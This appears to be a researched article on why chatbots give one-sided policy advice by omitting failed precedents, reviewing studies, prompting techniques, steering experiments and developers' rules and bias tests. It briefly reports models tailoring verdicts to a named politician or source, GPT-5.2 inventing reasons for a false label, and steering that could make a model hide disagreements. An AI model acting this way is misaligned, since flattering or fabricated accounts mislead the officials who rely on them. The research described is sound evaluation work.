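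The researchers chose 20 divisive American issues, such as abortion, gun control and school vouchers, and took 200 questions from Reddit posts. Five models answered normally. GPT-5.4 also wrote an answer for each side and a balanced answer with one short paragraph per side. Each of 7,434 Americans then rated four answers without knowing which model had written them. The approval scores are averages on a scale from 0 to 1.

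| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Claude, normal | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, normal | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT, normal | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok, normal | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Llama, normal | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| GPT, conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 |

The balanced answer was the neutral one on 12 of the 20 issues. People on both sides liked it only slightly less than an answer written for their own side, though on abortion conservatives liked it 26% less. Grok's normal answers had an equally small gap, but both sides usually liked other answers more.

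This is good evidence that people who disagree about a policy can approve of the same answer. It is much weaker evidence that the answer is complete, because participants rated it without a list of what it left out. A supporter and a sceptic of tutoring might both approve of the chatbot's reply if neither had heard of the seven other trials. Many policies also have no organised groups for and against them. After-school tutoring has few committed opponents, so nobody may object if an answer omits tutoring's failures.

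Stray and colleagues chose questions that depend on values, and they acknowledge that approval does not make an answer true. They expect each side to object to the other's misleading arguments, which would make answers more accurate, but they have not tested this. Some participants also rejected the idea of balance, including one who wrote, about an answer on school vouchers, that there were not two sides to consider.

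### When the evidence is lopsided

That participant may have been wrong about school vouchers, but the objection is sometimes right. If nine of the ten tutoring trials had found gains, a fair answer would say that tutoring usually works and mention the exception. Giving the exception half the answer would be false balance. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) traces false balance in journalism to the respectable aim of letting audiences hear both sides and decide, and notes that interest groups can exploit this aim to spread doubt.

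*Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested three models on settled science with users who sounded sceptical, and none shifted towards false balance. In response to them, Llama used nearly three times as much language asserting a scientific consensus. An LLM judge's scores, on a scale from 0 to 3, barely changed, which suggests that coarse ratings of balance can miss real differences between answers.

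Equal space for both sides is the easiest standard to apply, since software can count words. But this standard ignores the strength of the evidence and can hide null results. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) describes prompting a model to weigh the strongest evidence from both sides equally. On tutoring, a model prompted this way could cite one trial that found gains and one that found harm, but omit the most common result, which was no effect.

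Checking whether raters from both sides approve of an answer suits questions that evidence cannot settle, such as whether a small gain in test scores is worth a tax rise. However, raters cannot notice that an answer leaves out facts they do not know, and the method could penalise an accurate answer that one side dislikes.

Proportion to the evidence is the best of these standards when the question is whether a policy works, and a simple way to measure it is to check how much of the reference list an answer covers. But counting trials gives each one equal weight. If the three successful tutoring trials had enrolled 3,000 pupils each and the other seven only 60 each, the successes would account for about 96% of the pupils, and "three out of ten" would badly understate the case for tutoring. The list will also be skewed toward successes if researchers never published some of the failures.

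An overall success rate can also mislead if the answer ignores the conditions in each trial. Tutoring succeeded in all three trials that used qualified teachers and in none of the seven that used volunteers. An answer that said only that tutoring worked in three trials out of ten would be too pessimistic for a district with qualified teachers and too optimistic for one that can recruit only volunteers.

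## Changes to prompts and supplied sources

An official who gets a one-sided reply about tutoring cannot retrain the chatbot, but can change the question and often the documents the chatbot uses. No published study appears to have measured whether changing either makes a chatbot mention more of the places where a policy failed, so the grades below are based on tests of related tasks.

| Step | Closest test | Evidence that it would improve policy advice |
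|---|---|---|
| Supply full documents and ask for claims that match them | Research reports with citations | Moderate |
| Ask for mechanisms and confounders before a verdict | Predicting the results of 40 policy evaluations | Moderate, but a quirk of the test may explain much of the gain |
| Ask for a numerical forecast with a range | Forecasts of new trials | Good for the forecast, none for the advice written around it |
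| Describe the target setting | Predictions of published results and new trials | Mixed |
| Ask the question in both directions | Questions about social stereotypes | Plausible but untested on policy |
| Ask for failures and null results by name | Number puzzles | Plausible but untested on policy |

### A prompt before and after

The official's original question was short:

> Will smaller school classes raise test scores here?

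A fuller version, for an invented district, might read:

> Our district wants to cut classes from 27 pupils to 20, from kindergarten to third grade, in all 60 schools next September. One pupil in three is learning English, and we already struggle to fill teaching posts. Before giving a verdict, list the ways smaller classes could affect test scores and the other factors that could explain the results of earlier programmes. Name the most comparable programmes, including any that had no detectable effect or did harm, and give the place, period, class sizes and staffing of each. If you know of no failures, say so. Then estimate the change in reading scores after two years, in standard deviations, with an 80% range, and say which fact about our district most affects the estimate.

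Nobody has tested this prompt. The request for mechanisms and other explanations comes from the structured prompt that worked best in He's experiment. That prompt may have worked best largely because it stopped models from misreading the question. The request for a forecast is based on Vivalt's finding that recent models forecast trials well from a protocol. A stated range also makes it harder to hide that an effect is small or uncertain by saying only that a policy "works".

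The evidence for describing the district in the prompt is mixed. Longer protocols were associated with better forecasts in Vivalt's test, but longer summaries of the setting barely helped in EconCausal. The description is still worth including, because if the prompt leaves out the unfilled teaching posts, the model has no basis for warning that California had the same problem.

Some context can do harm. Training materials for officials often recommend telling the chatbot who the answer is for, but AlgorithmWatch found a case in which changing the named politician reversed the verdict on the evidence. In another of its small tests, a model rated an argument for nuclear power at 0.78 out of 1 when it was attributed to a university research institute, and at 0.58 when the same words were attributed to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which usually opposes nuclear power. The model marked the argument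 down for its unexpected source, whereas many people would find an argument more convincing if it came from a usual opponent. It seems safest to describe the place and leave out the minister, the party and the answer they hope for.

### Asking for failures by name

The closest test of this step uses a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. A player sees three numbers, such as 2, 4 and 6, that fit a hidden rule, then proposes other triples and learns whether each one fits. Someone who guesses "even numbers rising by two" and tries only triples like 8, 10, 12 will always hear "yes", even if the real rule is "any increasing numbers". Trying 1, 2, 3 would expose the mistake.

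In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 80 such games with each of 11 models. The models mostly proposed triples that fitted their current guess, and those that did so more often tended to solve fewer puzzles. The researchers then tried two prompts that psychologists had developed for people. In one, they told the model to pick a property of its last triple and construct a triple with the opposite property. In the other, they told it to look for two rules at once, the hidden rule and the rule for all the triples that break it.

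Among the six models that reason before answering, average success rose from 42% to 55% with the first prompt and 57% with the second. The five models that answered directly averaged 19% at first, 25% with the first prompt and 13% with the second, so an instruction to consider the opposite did not reliably help them. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model in the test, improved only from 73% to 78%.

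These puzzles give true feedback after every guess, but a chatbot asked for failed class-size programmes can draw only on its memory or a web search. It could invent a failure or offer one from a barely comparable programme. Adas and colleagues also found that models very readily argue against a sound claim on request. The longer prompt therefore asks for the most comparable programmes, *including* failures, instead of failures alone, but an official should still check each case.

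### Asking in both directions

Lim, Kim and Whang (2026), in *DeFrame*, automated a version of this step to reduce social bias. They had noticed that a model may reject the statement "men are more rational than women" but accept "women are more emotional than men", which expresses much the same stereotype. Their method has three stages and takes four calls to the model:

1. The model answers the question, then rewrites the question with the opposite framing.
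2. It compares the two versions and writes a short guideline for answering both fairly and consistently.
3. It revises its first answer in line with the guideline.

The model might rewrite the policy question "Why do small classes raise scores?" as "Why do small classes fail to raise scores?" and infer that a fair answer should report both kinds of result.

Across eight small models, the method reduced bias on a standard set of multiple-choice questions by 93% on average, and reduced the difference in bias between positive and negative framings by 92%. But these questions describe two people without giving enough information to choose between them, so the right answer is always "unknown". A model that learned to answer "unknown" every time would score perfectly. The equivalent answer in policy advice is "it depends", which is safe but of little use to someone setting a budget.

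Lim and colleagues also added the stages one at a time. For Llama 3.1 8B on questions about disability, telling the model only to revise its answer cut the bias score from 7.0 to 1.5, and the full method cut it to 0.2. The opposite framing mattered more for consistency. Revision alone cut the difference between framings from 12.3 points to 2.1, and the difference fell to 0.2 only when the model also used the rewritten question.

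A second test used written answers, which are closer to policy advice. The same model's rate of harmful responses fell from 4.7% to 1.7%, and the difference between framings fell by just under half, from 3.1 points to 1.7. This result is a better guide than the 92% figure to how the method might affect answers to an official's question, though the test still concerned stereotypes and most of the models were small.

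DeFrame also cannot supply a case that the model did not recall or retrieve. An official can work around this by asking about successes in one conversation and failures in another, then combining the cases. In *DeepTRACE*'s bottled-water example, someone who first asked for reasons to introduce a ban would then also have seen the university where a ban backfired.

### Giving the model whole documents

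The best-tested step comes from Singha Roy and colleagues, who had two models rewrite research reports on 61 questions under four conditions. The models either searched the web or received the full text of the documents cited in their original reports, and they either were or were not told to match each claim to the strength of its evidence. An LLM judge rated these shares of the main conclusions as materially overstated.

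| Condition | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search with instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents with instructions | 12% | 25% |

The instructions did little for Luna until it had the documents, which makes sense because a model that has read only a search excerpt cannot report a limitation that appears elsewhere in the document. Sonnet responded more to the instructions alone, but both models improved most when the two changes were combined. The improved reports were longer than the originals but had slightly fewer main conclusions, so some of the improvement may come from having more room for qualifications.

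The revised reports often kept the same recommendation but stated it less absolutely. One report, on how AI systems can learn new tasks without forgetting old ones, originally ruled out permanently freezing parts of the system, even though some of the papers it cited had found that freezing works. A revised version, written from full documents with instructions, listed freezing as one of several options.

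This is the most useful result for an office that can upload files. But the models received only documents that a search had already returned, whereas an office that uploads its own files is responsible for selecting the precedents.

### When the documents favour one side

One-sided sources can sway a model even when the question is neutral. In *MILLSTONE*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) took 107 disputed issues from ProCon, the debate website that *DeepTRACE* also used, and rewrote the questions to favour neither side. They then had nine models choose a position when given no arguments, arguments for one side only, a three-to-one mixture, or equal numbers for both sides. They tested five models on all 107 issues and the other four on ten issues on which the first five disagreed strongly.

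Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers on whether to take down historic statues show the effect clearly.

| Arguments supplied | Share of answers on the side the arguments favoured |
|---|---|
| None | Evenly split |
| Only for removal | 100% |
| Only against removal | 97.2% |
| Three for removal, one against | 93.3% |
| Three against removal, one for | 59.4% |

An adviser that retrieves only favourable pages would be in the situation shown in the second row. Even if the official's question were fair and every page were accurate, the adviser would still reach the same conclusion nearly every time.

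The last row suggests that a single dissenting page can help a great deal, but other results show that models' answers do not simply reflect the balance of the arguments supplied. When given only arguments against the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law, Llama 3.1 405B opposed the law in all of its answers. Adding one argument in favour reduced the share of opposing answers to 6.7%, although most of the arguments were still against the law. The model may have returned to its prior position. Adding one report on a failed programme could therefore leave an answer unchanged or overturn it, and neither result would be proportionate to the evidence.

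Triedman and Shmatikov's overall score suggests that complete reversals are the exception, although they say that an authoritative source can easily sway a model. The score runs from 0 to 100 and counts only changes in a model's most common position. Under its weights, a model that started firmly on one side of every issue and reversed completely whenever most of the arguments opposed it would score about 33. The five models that faced every issue scored between 5.2 and 7.1, equivalent to complete reversals on about one issue in five or six. On many issues, the models had a firm position before they saw any arguments.

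With no arguments supplied, all five models also took the "pro" side more often than the "con" side, on between 58% and 79% of issues. This could reflect a tendency to endorse whatever someone proposes, which would matter to officials, or the "pro" side may have had the better case more often. The issues are matters of opinion, and the models had to pick a side. Evaluation reports might influence a current model's written advice less or more than the supplied arguments influenced these choices.

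### When the documents disagree

Even when the office supplies evidence on both sides, the model may rely on one document and omit the other. *Hidden Commitment* (Assefa and Cho, 2026) studied this with Qwen3.5 0.8B, a very small open model. Each of 1,500 questions came with two documents that gave incompatible answers, such as 1996 and 1989 for the release of the first Pokémon game.

The model mentioned the conflict in only 35.3% of its answers, even when told to describe any disagreement before answering. This included 22.4% that left the question open and 12.9% that acknowledged the conflict but still favoured one document. Nearly half of all its answers gave one side as plain fact. The instruction probably helped, since an audit found that the model mentioned a conflict unprompted 10.9% of the time, but the two runs differed in other ways. Assefa and Cho also tried a more general sceptical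 prompt that told the model to doubt every claim and not to follow either document blindly. They give no overall success rate for it, so there is no good reason to prefer it to directly asking the model to describe disagreements.

As a language model writes, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. The researchers then averaged these numbers separately for answers that used the first document and answers that used the second. The difference between the two averages gave a direction in the model's internal activity, and a new answer's position along that direction almost perfectly identified which document the model had used. Steering, which means adding to the internal activity along a chosen direction, could also change which document the model used. Without steering, the model used the second document in 51.5% of a set of test answers. With steering, this rose to 74.7% or fell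 to 32.2%, depending on which way the researchers steered.

Reporting the conflict depended on a different direction, in a later layer. The researchers steered along it in 109 cases where the model had not followed the instruction to report the conflict and could not answer from memory. The model then mentioned the conflict in 20 cases, or 29 with stronger steering. Adding another direction, meant to stop the model from defaulting to one answer, raised this to 46, while 56 answers remained one-sided. In the Pokémon example, the steered model gave both dates and said that the documents could not establish which was correct.

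An official using ChatGPT or Claude cannot steer the model this way, because the technique requires access to the model's internal activity. An office that runs an open model on its own computers could. However, the results come from one tiny model, and steering failed in more than half of the hard cases. The same method could make a model hide disagreements.

Policy evidence is harder in one respect, because a model has to treat documents as relevant to the same decision even when they do not contradict each other. The reports from Tennessee and California can both be right, unlike the two Pokémon dates. A reasonable precaution is to have the model state each document's result and main conditions in one line before it gives any advice, so that the official can see whether the final answer omits a document. This precaution is also plausible but untested.

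### Guidelines for officials

In August 2026 AlgorithmWatch published *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers*, guidelines by Helming and Marsh for politicians and officials who use chatbots. The guidelines start from the principle that every output is a first draft reflecting choices the user did not make. They require users to show how they challenged or accepted those choices, and organisations to discuss what their staff learn.

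The guidelines turn these principles into seven steps. An office decides whether its use of a chatbot could influence a decision, names one person to be responsible and another to check, and makes sure both know the risks. The responsible person then challenges the answers and keeps a short record, which the second person reviews. The team looks over a sample of its work from time to time.

The fourth step, challenging the answers, is the most likely to uncover missing evidence. It involves varying the prompt, consulting human experts, and searching databases and the research literature without the chatbot. In a fictional example, transport officials ask how to reduce congestion and the chatbot recommends charging drivers. The officials later realise that they have asked only for positive cases, so they request critiques from the perspectives of small businesses and commuters. Their manager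 also notices that the sources are international and suggests adding data on their own cities.

These are good habits, and the second directly addresses missing context. But the critiques concern whose interests a charge might harm, not where a charge has failed to reduce traffic. A better way to find omitted cases is the manager's plan to ask outside experts for their own proposals before showing them the chatbot's shortlist, so that the shortlist doesn't limit the discussion.

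*The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026) offers a shorter framework for policymakers. CRAFT stands for control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency. Rigour means checking a model's claims against original sources and human expertise. Of these two checks, only human expertise is likely to reveal a case the model omitted.

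The fairness principle addresses the problem more directly. It requires policymakers to identify who or what the model has under-represented and to add information from other sources. Fourie and colleagues are mainly concerned with people, countries and perspectives that are scarce in the training data, but looking for such gaps could also lead an official to seek out unpublished evaluations or programmes in poorer countries. The other three principles make it easier to find out who relied on a one-sided answer, but do less to supply what it left out.

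Neither document reports a test of its recommendations. An office could test them by randomly assigning officials to follow the guidelines or work as usual, then counting how many comparable failures from a list drawn up beforehand appear in their briefings. It should also record the time taken, because the AlgorithmWatch procedure needs at least two people and a written record, and officials often use chatbots because they have little time.

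## Changes to training data and developers' rules

Few officials will write a prompt as long as the one for the invented school district. Developers could instead change a model's training data, or the rules it is trained to follow, so that a short question gets a fuller answer.

### How training could produce the fault

The written record may favour successes even before developers select training data from it. Journals are more likely to accept a study that finds an effect than one that does not, and researchers leave some disappointing results unpublished, a pattern known as publication bias. Newspapers, charities and governments may then repeat the successes more often than the failures.

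Selective publication and selective retelling compound each other. Suppose 100 districts try a tutoring programme and 20 see clear gains. If researchers publish 90% of the successes and 30% of the other results, they will publish 18 successes and 24 other results, a success rate of 43% instead of 20%. If ten web pages retell each published success and two retell each of the others, 180 of the 228 pages, or 79%, will describe a success. A model trained on those pages could associate tutoring with gains even though every page is accurate.

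The claim that publication bias distorts models' policy answers is still a conjecture. Models' trouble with null results in EconCausal fits the claim, but a model that always chose the most likely label would have the same trouble. In Vivalt's forecasting test, recent models forecast the effect sizes in new trials well, which is some evidence against a large distortion. They would probably have done worse if the literature had badly inflated their estimates.

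Retelling could also do harm, though this too is a conjecture, even if a model's forecasts are sound, because the model might still mention only the most widely discussed cases. The closest evidence is the outsized housing budgets in Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán's study, but it is unclear whether those budgets reflect the volume of public debate.

Preference training, which steers a model towards answers raters prefer, may also be a cause. A rater who has never heard of California's programme has little reason to prefer a longer, more hesitant answer that mentions it. In Lee and colleagues' comparison, further training widened the political gaps in the two Qwen models, but this does not show that a preference for confident answers was responsible.

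### What a training example could contain

A developer could counter these pressures by storing findings, including null results, with the settings they came from, and by pairing studies in which the same policy had different effects. Raters could also reward answers that cover unfavourable evidence. A single invented example for preference training might combine all of these measures.

| Part | Content |
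|---|---|
| Question | A district that struggles to fill teaching posts asks whether cutting classes from 27 pupils to 20 will raise reading scores. |
| First finding | Tennessee, 1985–89. Random assignment to classes of 13–17 or 22–25. Reading gains of 0.21 to 0.34 SD. No shortage of teachers. |
| Second finding | California, from 1996. Statewide cut from an average of 29 to 20 or fewer. Official evaluation inconclusive. Share of teachers without full credentials rose from 1.8% to 12.5%. |
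| Preferred answer | "Perhaps a small gain, if you can staff the extra classes. Tennessee's trial found clear gains, but its classes were smaller and it had enough teachers. California's cut was closer to yours. Its results were unclear, and it ran short of qualified teachers." |
| Rejected answer | "Yes. A large randomised trial in Tennessee found higher reading scores in every grade from kindergarten to third." |
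| Reason | Both answers are accurate, but the second omits the more similar case and the staffing problem. |

A model trained only on examples like this might learn that the longer answer is always better, or that the right answer is always "perhaps". The training set would also need questions where the evidence strongly favors one side and a plain yes or no is correct.

Null results in training data should include an estimate and a margin of error, not just a label like EconCausal's "none". Trial registries could help developers find unpublished results.

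The mix of pairs is harder to get right. About 70% of EconCausal's pairs agree, so training on a similar mix would usually reward a model for copying the precedent. Training only on disagreeing pairs would wrongly teach it that precedents never carry over. A developer could include both kinds and track accuracy on each separately. When the reason for a difference is documented, the pair should include it. Otherwise the model might learn to make up reasons, as GPT-5.2 did when Lee and colleagues showed it a false label.

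Raters would also need a reference list of cases. One possible measure of coverage is

coverage gap = share of favourable results reported − share of unfavourable results reported.

The chatbot's reply about tutoring reported all three successes and none of the seven other trials, so its gap is 1, the largest possible. A reply has a gap of 0 if it reports all ten trials, but also if it reports none, so the reward would have to include total coverage as well. It would also have to count only results that match the list, because otherwise a model could earn the reward by inventing failures.

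### Anthropic's training for political balance

Anthropic already trains its Claude models for political balance, a related goal. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes "character training", a form of reinforcement learning that rewards responses closer to a written list of traits. One trait is to answer so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal. Another is to explain different perspectives instead of defending one.

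Anthropic calls the process experimental and gives no scores for the same model with and without it, so its benefit and side effects are unclear. One of the traits might even discourage a model from volunteering counterexamples. According to that trait, it is not Claude's place "to push humans to challenge their perspectives" on topics that might involve biases. An official enthusiastic about small classes needs an adviser who will mention California without being asked. The trait also includes a call for objective data, which could include California, so it could instead encourage the model to offer counterexamples.

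Anthropic also steers Claude with a system prompt in its own chatbot. Anthropic says this prompt can make a substantial difference, but organisations that build their own tools on Claude can configure the model differently. A government department with such a tool should not assume that its staff get the same balance as users of the public chatbot.

Anthropic's list of ideal behaviours includes giving balanced information on political questions and multiple perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. It also includes being accurate and comprehensive on any topic. This item is the most relevant to selective precedent because it applies even without a political dispute. Anthropic's broader statement of values is its constitution, which later training is meant to make Claude follow. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Zvi Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character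 and virtue with OpenAI's greater reliance on principles and rules of action.

### OpenAI's rules

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI introduced the current version on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, organising it around five values that include faithfulness to human intent and honesty. The company dropped most of its detailed guidance on style but kept a firmer expectation of objectivity, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). Users and developers may explicitly request a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that they want one from what it thinks they would like to hear.

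Mowshowitz quotes an example in which a user who once described themselves as a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision on government agencies. The good answer reports what supporters and critics of the decision think, while the bad one adopts the critics' view without saying so. A model that followed this rule should not reverse its assessment of the evidence when a prompt names a different politician, as a model did in one of AlgorithmWatch's tests.

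When a model helps someone compare job offers, it may use priorities the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, but it must state those assumptions and let the person correct them. When context is missing in policy advice, the equivalent would be to point out that an estimate assumes a school district can hire enough teachers.

Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. This seems fair for the court example. In a harder example, a user with no stated politics would ask whether small classes work, after a search had returned five pages about Tennessee and none about California.

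OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested compliance with an earlier version of the Spec on 596 prompts. An LLM judge rated 89% of GPT-5 Thinking's responses and 87% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's as compliant. The prompts cover 225 points in the Spec, with fewer than three prompts per point on average, so a model could score high overall and still often break a particular rule. Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously.

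### OpenAI's test for political bias

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a narrower test of about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranges from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 Thinking graded the answers for five faults, such as presenting political opinions as the model's own or amplifying the user's slant.

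The fault closest to selective precedent is "asymmetric coverage", in which an answer emphasises one perspective or omits others when several are legitimate and the user has not asked for one side. OpenAI also recognises that selective evidence can make an answer biased even when every fact in it is correct.

This definition's exception for requests would allow a one-sided answer to an official who writes "Give me the evidence that small classes work". The current Model Spec also allows users to ask for a perspective. But the official may not realise how much the request leaves out.

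Bias scores run from 0 to 1, and lower scores mean less bias. OpenAI reports worst-case scores of 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, both older models, and says the GPT-5 models improved on its older models by about 30%. Its reference answers, written to illustrate objectivity, also scored above zero. Asymmetric coverage remained one of the three most common faults. Answers to neutral or slightly slanted questions showed little bias, while strongly charged liberal questions had the largest effect on bias.

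The company also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses, including recipes and computer code, show signs of political bias. If one response in 500 concerned a political dispute, 0.01% of all responses would equal 5% of the political ones. The test also excluded web search, so it could not detect one-sidedness from the order of search results.

### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic tests a model by requesting help with the same political topic from two opposing positions and comparing the two responses. The test uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The tasks include writing persuasive essays and jokes, as well as answering questions such as what research supports a position. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the responses on three measures. These are Anthropic's November 2025 results for the four models with published figures on all three.

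| Model | Even-handed | Acknowledged opposing views | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | Near 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score for even-handedness, at 97%, and GPT-5 scored 89%.

The first column measures even-handedness, or whether a model helps both sides equally well. A model can do that by writing two equally one-sided answers, but an official usually sees only one of them. The second column is closer to what the official needs, and even the best model in the table scored below half on it. That doesn't mean more than half of its answers were faulty, because nobody expects a persuasive essay or a joke to include the other side's case.

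Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that without a system prompt, Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% for even-handedness, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5, and its refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. But the gain in even-handedness came from humorous stories with a political position and from requests to persuade the user, so it is little evidence that the model had become better at weighing research on a policy. Anthropic has since released a successor, and Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, notes that some of its safeguards results are worse, though most remain very high.

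### Criticism of the companies' tests

Stray and colleagues describe the companies' neutrality tests as proprietary, with "opaque methodological details". They also object that the tests cover only the American divide between liberals and conservatives, and lack both human evaluations and rigorous definitions of terms such as "balance".

The charge of opacity applies more to OpenAI than to Anthropic. OpenAI published only a simplified version of its grader's instructions, which left out the guidance on each of the five faults. Anthropic released its prompts and grader instructions in November 2025, so outsiders can rerun the test or change it. Anthropic also had GPT-5 grade some of the responses, and GPT-5 agreed with Anthropic's own grader on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% agreement between human graders in a similar exercise.

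Models that agree can still share blind spots, such as the trouble with omissions that Fox and colleagues found in LLM judges. The two graders also differed. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but had not done what the user asked.

The objection about American politics applies to both companies. Anthropic acknowledges that it focused mainly on current debates in the United States and scored only single replies. OpenAI began with American English, but it says early results suggest the same kinds of bias appear in other regions.

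According to a critique published by NEPC, an education policy centre at the University of Colorado, adding bias to a question changes the question, so versions slanted strongly in opposite directions might not deserve similar answers. The critique also objects to treating two-sided answers as unbiased, since some topics, such as flat-earth theory, don't call for both sides. OpenAI's definition partly meets the second objection by requiring several legitimate viewpoints, but the grader still has to decide which are legitimate.

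### Questions with no partisan divide

Checks for balance between political sides would probably miss selective precedent on a question such as whether after-school tutoring works. The chatbot's one-sided reply about tutoring favours no party, so OpenAI's grader, which measures political bias, might not flag it. Anthropic's method requires two opposing political positions, and the tutoring question has no obvious pair.

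The tests could also miss selective precedent on a partisan question. If a model gave Democrats and Republicans the same list of successful programmes and left out the failures, it would treat them equally but mislead both. The companies' rules are broader than these tests, because objectivity and comprehensiveness should apply to questions about tutoring as much as to questions about abortion.

A tester could adapt Anthropic's method by replacing the political positions with hopeful, doubtful and neutral questions about tutoring, each asked in a separate conversation. If the seven unsuccessful trials appeared in the model's answer to the doubtful question but not the neutral one, the problem would be its selection of evidence rather than a lack of knowledge.
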